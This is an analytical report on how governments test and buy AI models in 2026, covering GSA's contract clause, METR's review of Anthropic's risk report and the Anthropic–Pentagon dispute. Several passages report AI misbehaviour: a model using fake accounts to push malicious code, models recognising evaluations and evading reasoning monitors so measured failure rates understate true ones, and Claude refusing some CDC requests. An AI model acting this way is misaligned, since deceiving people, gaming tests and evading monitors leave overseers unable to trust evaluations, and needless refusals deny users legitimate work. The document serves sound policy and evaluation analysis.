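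A buyer would still have to decide what to do with the score. A model that gets 67 percent right is more useful than one that gets 50 percent, both to a chemist and to someone trying to poison people. A military laboratory and a school district could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Max Fenkell of Scale said the government has to make the policy decisions itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, but it can still produce results that embarrass them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. Anthropic may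 have trained them better, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. The improvement should reassure a buyer only if better training explains it.

Neither institute buys AI for other agencies, and publishing a bad result doesn't cancel a contract. Their findings bind a buyer only if purchasing rules or the contract refer to them. US agencies can't easily rely on a national standard instead. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and its text was still secret the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Agencies can't write the framework into contracts if they and their vendors haven't read it.

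### One agency testing for the rest

Agencies that use GSA's USAi platform can leave both the buying and the testing of AI to GSA. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads the platform's technical design, called this "the boring work" and said it lets agencies "just rapidly turn the key". He argued that agencies had previously run many separate pilots and repeatedly solved the same problems.

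Sharing tests makes sense when many agencies need to know the same thing, such as whether a model resists known attacks. GSA can hire specialists whom a small agency couldn't afford, and it can leave an unsafe model off the platform. But it can't test every use. A model that summarises public comments well may still misread disability regulations, and a benefits agency will have to test for that itself. Each agency also needs to see GSA's test results, not just the list of accepted models, because a fault that hardly matters in a press office could be serious in a benefits system.

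The Commerce Department wants to work with GSA on evaluating AI. Its technology chief, Moksh Jawa, suggested that the department's National AI Center could act as an "evaluative front end" for companies that want to sell to agencies (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The centre opened in March 2026 to help American AI companies sell abroad. Its staff may know the industry well, but an office that exists to promote companies has little reason to publish results that would hurt their sales.

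Some AI models also reach agencies through services that the government has already reviewed. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had authorised. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier. The timing doesn't show that agencies ignored a failed test, and OpenAI may have fixed the cause by then. But a security review of a cloud service mainly covers how the company protects data, so it provides little evidence of what a new model will do when it works on a task alone.

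FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High, which agencies were already using, is a better-documented case of officials going ahead despite a poor assessment. GSA should find it easier to reject a model, because switching models on a shared platform costs an agency less than replacing its email and files.

### What METR could learn from Anthropic's documents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had more access to some developers than most government buyers can expect. Its work on Anthropic is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from material a vendor supplies.

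Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, is unlikely. The company claims that its models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of the remaining problems.

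Two months later, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes after receiving its comments.

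The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to its models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a buyer can't assume that the conclusion will hold for the next model, since greater capability would remove the main reason for it.

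The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but could not run their own tests or look for evidence that Anthropic had never written down. METR had much better access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and saw extensive non-public data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models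 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can check less of this second assessment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on the missing evidence, which is an important protection. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have disagreed with METR.

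Deeper access can therefore produce a better-informed verdict, but one the public has to take on trust. Governments might get around this by having officials with security clearances examine the evidence without publishing it. Those officials would need enough expertise to understand the evidence and a vendor willing to share it.

Even full access would not settle everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. METR had no agreed standard to check against, as an aircraft inspector has with a wing's fatigue limit, so it had to judge whether an argument was convincing.

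METR was also answering a different question from a typical buyer's, because it studies catastrophic risks. Both Anthropic's report and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, deal largely with AI that the companies use internally. A defence ministry might care a great deal about those risks, but the benefits agency would learn almost nothing from these reports about whether the assistant will give claimants the right answer.

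### Models that notice they are being tested

All of these testers face the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its argument that the company's models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

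Suppose an assistant improperly reveals a file in 2 percent of ordinary cases but never does so when it recognises a test. The rate that testers measure is then:

Measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests the model recognises)

If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the testers will measure 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. A new version might also appear safer than the old one just because it is better at spotting tests, the possibility that the UK institute and Anthropic disagreed about.

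The effect is probably smaller for honest mistakes. A model that hasn't learned a regulation can't answer correctly just because it detects signs of a test, though it might take more care. The problem mainly affects tests for behavior that a model has learned testers disapprove of.

The buying agency can test the assistant with real letters, real software and the instructions its staff normally write, so its trial will look more like ordinary work than a laboratory's artificial scenario does. It can also keep checking a random sample of the assistant's answers after the purchase, when there is no test for the model to detect. These checks can't show how the assistant handles a rare attack until one happens, so the agency still needs specialists to stage such attacks.

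## What do AI contracts require, and who shaped the terms?

An agency's right to test an AI system after buying it, or to stop using it, depends on the contract. The best-documented set of terms is a clause that GSA wrote in 2026 for purchases of large language models. GSA published two drafts and put a third version into force on 19 October. Vendors filed their objections publicly, so readers can compare their requests with the terms in force.

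Vendors got much of what they wanted on intellectual property and liability. GSA kept its right to test models for safety and broadened its right to suspend them. But most of the clause protects government data, and its safety terms mainly give agencies powers they don't have to use.

### Two drafts and a final text

Agencies order many commercial products from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts with terms agreed in advance. On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed adding the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, to the contracts for AI. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) described this as a break from about ten years of GSA moving towards the software industry's own terms. Vendors had two weeks to comment. At their request, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update,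 according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

GSA published a revised draft of the clause in June with an official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. It then issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes an agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the new terms to existing contracts, so the terms may never cover an assistant that an agency bought in the summer.

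The table's March column comes from the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column draws on law firms' analyses and on passages quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The last column follows Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

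| Term | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the government | Automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks | Kept, but the government must disclose enough for the vendor to fix faults | Right kept, covering safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | The same | Within seven days, for a "material change" |
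| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Factual accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful | The model "must be truthful" | "Reasonable efforts" to make it respond factually |
| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Ban dropped | Will reports no return of the ban |
| Liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
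| Subcontractors | The contractor answers for its AI providers' compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties only for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open models | No exception from a ban on foreign AI components | Open-source components allowed, with safeguards | Some foreign-control duties lifted for fully open models and open-source components, but not for open-weight models |

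### What vendors asked for and got

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement is an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government. In its August filing, the Coalition proposed new wording for each paragraph of the June draft that it objected to.

The final text most closely matches the requests of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement on intellectual property. The June draft protected only a contractor's "pre-existing" material. The Coalition wanted the same protection for material that a contractor develops independently after signing, and the final definition includes it. The draft also gave the government everything the model produced, even output that drew on the contractor's own data. The Coalition asked for an exception, and the final text excludes the underlying data. These changes matter a good deal to vendors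 but have little to do with safety.

Vendors also got a limit on what they might owe for decommissioning a system, or taking it out of service. The March draft made a contractor liable for all reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency ended the contract because the system broke the rules on truthfulness and neutrality. The June draft required written notice first and introduced a cap, but left the percentage blank. The Coalition objected that companies couldn't judge the risk of a bid without the figure, and asked for a standard cap. GSA set it at 25 percent of the affected order.

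Suppose the benefits agency has ordered an assistant for 1,000 users at $191 each, and removing it would cost $100,000. The vendor's liability stops at:

0.25 × $191,000 = $47,750

The agency would pay the other $52,250. On a one-dollar promotional order, the cap would be 25 cents. A cap based on the order's price protects the agency least when the vendor has heavily discounted the product.

The chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir thought the June draft put duties on the wrong companies. The draft had separate requirements for a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that these would reach companies with no government contract. Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final version passes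 duties down only to subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia wanted.

Another change removed contractors' internal use of AI from the clause. In its first-round comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) had asked GSA to exclude incidental uses. A consultant who uses a chatbot to help draft a report now generally falls outside the clause, unless the government will receive or use the chatbot or the contracting officer decides otherwise. This exclusion seems reasonable for a clause about buying AI, although the government's data may still pass through the consultant's chatbot.

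*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that some vendors had warned they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts. GSA's spokesperson said the agency had used the feedback partly to "improve commercial workability".

It is still hard to prove that a particular comment caused a particular change. GSA doesn't plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of its old and new rules, and in the January version of the memo that now contains the clause, GSA (2026) encouraged readers to make their own with AI tools. The evidence for vendor influence is therefore mostly similar wording and convenient timing. That evidence is stronger for the definition of a contractor's own data than for a number like 25 percent.

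People other than vendors also made requests. At the July session, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test for deciding when records of the government's AI use need protection. It covered records that together reveal how an agency works, even if no single record does. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that the final definition uses nearly the same questions as her test.

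### What GSA kept or strengthened

The broader right of suspension is the clearest change against vendors' interests. Both drafts let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that suspension required a performance problem. The final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time".

This partly solves the problem Hart and colleagues described, in which a buyer can't prove in court that quality has fallen. An agency that suspects its assistant is leaking files can now stop using it without first proving a fault. Suspension would also make work harder for the agency, because its staff would have to answer claimants' letters without the assistant. It would be much easier for an agency with a second approved product.

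GSA also refused several of the Coalition's requests. The Coalition asked GSA to exclude AI features in ordinary commercial products, including large office platforms. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that use language models when the government is buying them and the AI is a material feature. This matters because vendors often add AI to software that an agency already uses, as Johnson and colleagues found in American cities.

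The Coalition also wanted the clause to override vendors' own terms only on data security. According to Wiley, the final clause still overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, including terms a user accepts with a click. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the whole proposal.

GSA made only partial concessions on open models. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter in July urging the protection of open-weight models. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to exempt developers that publish a model but don't host it. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the June duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

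The final clause relaxes the requirements on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as the trained parameters. Open-weight models, which include most of the best-known open models, don't get this exception. But a developer that never handles government data appears to fall outside the new definition of a subcontractor, so the industry may still have gotten much of what it wanted from an exemption.

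The deadline for reporting weakened safeguards stayed at seven days. The Coalition had argued that a contractor using someone else's model often wouldn't know about a change, and wanted the duty limited to what the contractor knew or could reasonably discover. GSA instead narrowed the duty to a "material change". Similarly, the June draft required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours, but the final version requires this only for material violations.

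The duty to check subcontractors is harder to classify. The June draft required "due diligence", and the final text requires "best efforts". Will presents the final wording as stricter. Wiley describes it as requiring best efforts to conduct due diligence, which might be easier to satisfy than a duty to conduct it.

### The ban on refusals

In one case, more vendor control may have protected safety. Under GSA's March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its vendor's discretionary policies. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that GSA proposed these terms soon after the government's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses.

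The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, but many safeguards work outside the model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with malicious software. A vendor that kept such a filter because of its own policy, rather than a law, could have been in breach.

According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft dropped both the ban and the broad licence. PSC had commented on the March draft and later welcomed the narrower licence, but it isn't clear who persuaded GSA to remove the ban.

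This can fairly be called a win for vendors, but not a loss for safety. An agency may have good reasons to object to a refusal, such as when a model won't summarise a police report because it describes violence. A ban on every discretionary refusal would have fixed that problem, but it would also have removed safeguards the agency might have wanted.

### The White House's part in the terms

The clause's rule on truthfulness came from President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", not from vendors or GSA. Harper (2026) recounts in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order required models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to avoid favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). GSA copied much of this wording into its drafts.

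The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the order's principles. The stricter June draft required them to "ensure" that they developed and monitored the model in line with principles that included truthfulness. The Coalition replied that no existing model could guarantee accurate answers in all circumstances, and asked for "commercially reasonable efforts". GSA's final text requires "reasonable efforts", which is a large concession from the June draft but a fairly small one from the March draft.

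The Coalition's objection is sound. A duty that every model breaks sometimes doesn't make models more accurate, and it lets officials punish whichever vendors they dislike. But a duty of reasonable efforts is hard to enforce. To prove a breach, the agency would need to know how the vendor designed and trained the model, and vendors seldom disclose that. The agency could more easily enforce a limit on measured mistakes, such as no more than 50 wrong answers in a test of 1,000 claimants' letters.

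The Coalition asked for "objective, testable criteria" for political neutrality. GSA instead removed most of the neutrality language, a change that civil liberties groups had also sought. Tillipman, who thought the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, welcomed the change. The government still reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

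Three memos from the White House budget office (OMB), two of them from April 2025, form the background to GSA's draft clause. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it and to write an assessment of its effects. M-25-22 covers buying AI and directs agencies to include certain terms in their contracts, such as those on data and lock-in. GSA issued the draft clause under M-25-22, but the clause also gives agencies a way to get the information they need for the assessments required by M-25-21.

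The third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to request a system card or similar document. It carries out the executive order on neutrality, so GSA can shorten its own clause without releasing vendors from the order.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect. The guidance contains a form for choosing what information to request and standard wording for solicitations and contracts. Military buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. According to Harper, the guidance is meant to help officials "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles of truthfulness and neutrality.

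GSA had just removed most mentions of these principles from its clause, while the Pentagon made them the subject of its templates. A vendor may therefore face rather different terms from GSA and the Pentagon. Harper gives no indication that the Pentagon's templates cover tests of whether a model resists attacks or gives a commander sound advice.

These rules are evidence that governments can impose requirements on a finished commercial product. The White House wrote the model behaviour it wanted into purchasing rules within months. Vendors softened the wording but did not remove the requirement. The administration has not made a comparable effort to set a purchasing standard for resistance to attacks, which suggests that its priorities partly explain the gap in safety requirements.

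### Which terms concern safety

Most of the March draft dealt with data. The government would own what its staff typed into the system and what the system produced. The vendor could not train models on that material, and would have to restrict its employees' access to it and delete it when the contract ended. These rules would protect claimants' privacy, so they overlap with safety, but they would not stop the assistant from giving a claimant bad advice.

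Other terms concerned foreign AI. The March draft banned AI components that non-American companies made, developed or controlled. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft replaced the ban with a preference for American systems. Such terms may reduce the risk of foreign interference, but they don't show how well a model works.

The terms most relevant to safety are the agency's rights to test and suspend a model and the vendor's duty to report weakened safeguards. These could work together. If the vendor of the benefits assistant updates its model and discovers that the new version is easier to trick into revealing files, it must tell the agency within seven days. The agency can then suspend the assistant and run its own attacks on the new version before letting staff use it again.

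However, this notice can arrive after the change, because the seven days in the drafts began when the contractor identified the problem, which might be weeks after the update. If the assistant answers 1,000 letters a day, it could send another 7,000 answers between the discovery and the deadline.

The March draft had a more useful term for this purpose, which required vendors to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days, or a minor version for 15 days. An agency could then compare the two on the same letters before the old model was withdrawn. But the draft also allowed a vendor and an agency to revise this term and the seven-day notice in each order. An agency that badly wanted a product might have bargained both away, though it could not have revised the government's right to run tests in the same way.

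None of these terms sets a pass mark. The March draft let the government look for "material gaps" without defining the term, and Will's description of the final text mentions no pass mark. The right to run tests gives an agency almost nothing if it never runs any. The Army's headset programme had the same weakness.

The clause could require vendors to disclose more about their own safety tests. The March draft required them to provide system cards or equivalent documents on request, along with known limitations and performance figures. The only testing methods it specifically requested were those for checking compliance with the principles on truthfulness and neutrality. The final text still requests those methods. The March draft also covered any information the government needed to evaluate risks, which could have included safety tests, but only if an official thought to ask about them.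 By June, GSA had added an exception for trade secrets.

### The company that signs may not control the model

Many of the Coalition's members use other companies' language models in their software or services instead of building their own. The Coalition argued that these companies can't reveal how a model was trained, guarantee its neutrality or give early warning of an update, because the developer doesn't give them the necessary information. It described the developers' terms of service as "standardized" and "non-negotiable".

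The Coalition has an interest in lighter duties, but its account matches what Kuehnert and colleagues heard from city vendors. The Pentagon's October guidance also calls for more information from companies closer to the original developer. If the Coalition is right, a safety term in the main contract can fail even when the contractor willingly accepts it.

Assigning obligations to the companies that handle the data works well for privacy, because the company that stores the files is the one that can protect them, but it works less well for a model's behaviour. A developer may know that its model is easily tricked, while the company running the model on government servers has never tested for this. If the developer never handles the government's data, the clause may not apply to it, even though it knows most about the fault.

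The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the frontier companies and publish a list of those it had accepted. Contractors could then choose a model from the list without each having to negotiate the same concessions. This would also reduce the contractors' legal risk, but the proposal is sensible for the buyer because GSA already negotiates prices with these companies and has more bargaining power than an integrator with a few government orders.

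### Europe's model clauses

In March 2025, the EU updated its model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI. One version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version is for other AI. The clauses follow the structure of the EU's AI Act and require the supplier of a high-risk system to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They leave matters such as payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

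The European clauses deal more directly with how a system should work, while GSA's clause focuses more on who owns the data and where the model comes from. The high-risk version of the European clauses has annexes where the buyer describes the intended use and fills in the required levels of accuracy. The benefits agency could put its limit of 50 wrong answers in 1,000 there.

Public bodies don't have to use the European clauses, and a vendor can decline to sign them. How well the clauses work also depends on what officials write in the annexes. GSA's clause is mandatory in new GSA contracts for language models, so its safety terms, though weaker, may apply to more purchases.

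## What happens when the vendor wants stricter limits than the buyer?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon without a ban on two uses of its models. The Pentagon excluded the company and signed with a competitor. This reversed the usual worry about vendor-led buying, which is that the vendor will resist a safeguard the government wants. The outcome suggests that a frontier company can't impose its limits on a determined buyer. But the dispute was mostly about what the military may do with a model, and much less about how to tell whether the model works.

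### From a contract to a blacklist

When the Pentagon signed its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, its staff were already using Claude under a special usage policy. By January 2026, that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

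In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In his AI strategy memo, he gave officials 180 days to put an any-lawful-use term into every contract for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman quotes the memo's reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she interprets the instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

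On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the term. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

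More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed this wider ban.

The formal decision followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

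### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed" and said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The agreement allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the agreement means those laws and policies as they exist today. When Tillipman analysed the agreement in March, OpenAI had not released the full text or said what kind of contract it was.

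Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March Altman had announced amendments that bar the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could use its services only under a new agreement.

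### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond. She also found that the label did not meet the requirements of the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She thought this meant covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, since both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

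The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk covered by a 2018 supply-chain security law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

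Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that the majority thought the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic, and she did not. She had also been critical at the hearing in May, where Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said he agreed with her that turning to a "never-before-used blacklisting authority" was "fundamental overreach", Courthouse News reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a similar criticism of the majority, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

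On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports.

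The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon's exclusion stands, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies. Earlier rulings had produced roughly the same split by April, when MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

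### The case for the Pentagon

The government's main argument is that it should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses military power but not the head of an AI company. On this view, a supplier that can ban two lawful uses can later ban a third, perhaps during a war it opposes. If each vendor wrote its own bans, what a military unit could do would also depend on whose model it had. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that stays in a critical system and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

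Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the bans would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, but they would still have given a company a say in what counts as surveillance or human involvement.

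The second argument is about reliability. Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Michael's best evidence was a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Claude had also refused some requests from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Even a critic of the supply-chain label, writing in Lawfare, acknowledged that the government had some reason to worry about Anthropic.

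In his memo, Michael went further and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. This claim did not hold up in California, where Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their remaining objection was that they didn't trust the company.

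The general concern is still reasonable, because some vendors keep control of a deployed model. It seems to fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, since OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and controls access to them.

### The case for Anthropic

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that a supplier may still refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, as a tyre maker may refuse to supply a tyre for speeds at which it could burst. In an email to Michael, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

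This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Tests could support or undermine that claim, and a more reliable model might remove the objection.

On surveillance, one of Anthropic's reasons was of the same kind: Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its larger point was that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more accurate model would make that problem worse. Anthropic is entitled to this view and to turn down sales because of it, but the view is a political judgement, and knowing how Claude works doesn't give the company special authority on it.

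Both bans left many military uses open. The Washington Post reported that Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, was proposing targets in the US campaign against Iran. The military said humans made the final decisions, and Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did not cover that arrangement.

### An explicit ban and a reference to the law

Tillipman thinks the main difference between the two companies' approaches is who gets to interpret the limits.

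| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Allows any lawful use and refers to existing law and policy |
| Can a lawful use break the terms? | Yes | Probably not |
| Who interprets the limit? | The vendor has a say | The Pentagon, at least at first |
| Can the vendor see or block a use? | No | OpenAI says it can |

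Suppose the military has bought location data for 100,000 phones in an American city. An analyst asks a model which of the phones' owners have met a suspected foreign agent, and government lawyers consider this legal. Anthropic's terms might still forbid the request as mass surveillance, whereas under OpenAI's terms the lawyers' opinion would mostly decide whether it was allowed. The Pentagon could also argue that it was looking for a foreign agent, so it did not "intentionally" use the system to watch Americans. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may leave the prohibition with no effect.

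An explicit ban also needs interpreting, because the phrase "mass surveillance" leaves unclear whether the threshold is 100,000 people or 1,000. But the government can't settle that question just by changing its own reading of the law. This makes an explicit ban better protection against a government that stretches the law, but also harder for a government to accept.

Enforcing either limit is difficult. According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its bans, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would have learned of a breach only from someone else, after the surveillance or attack had already happened. Its last resort was to withdraw the model, but even that might have failed because,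 according to the Washington Post, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

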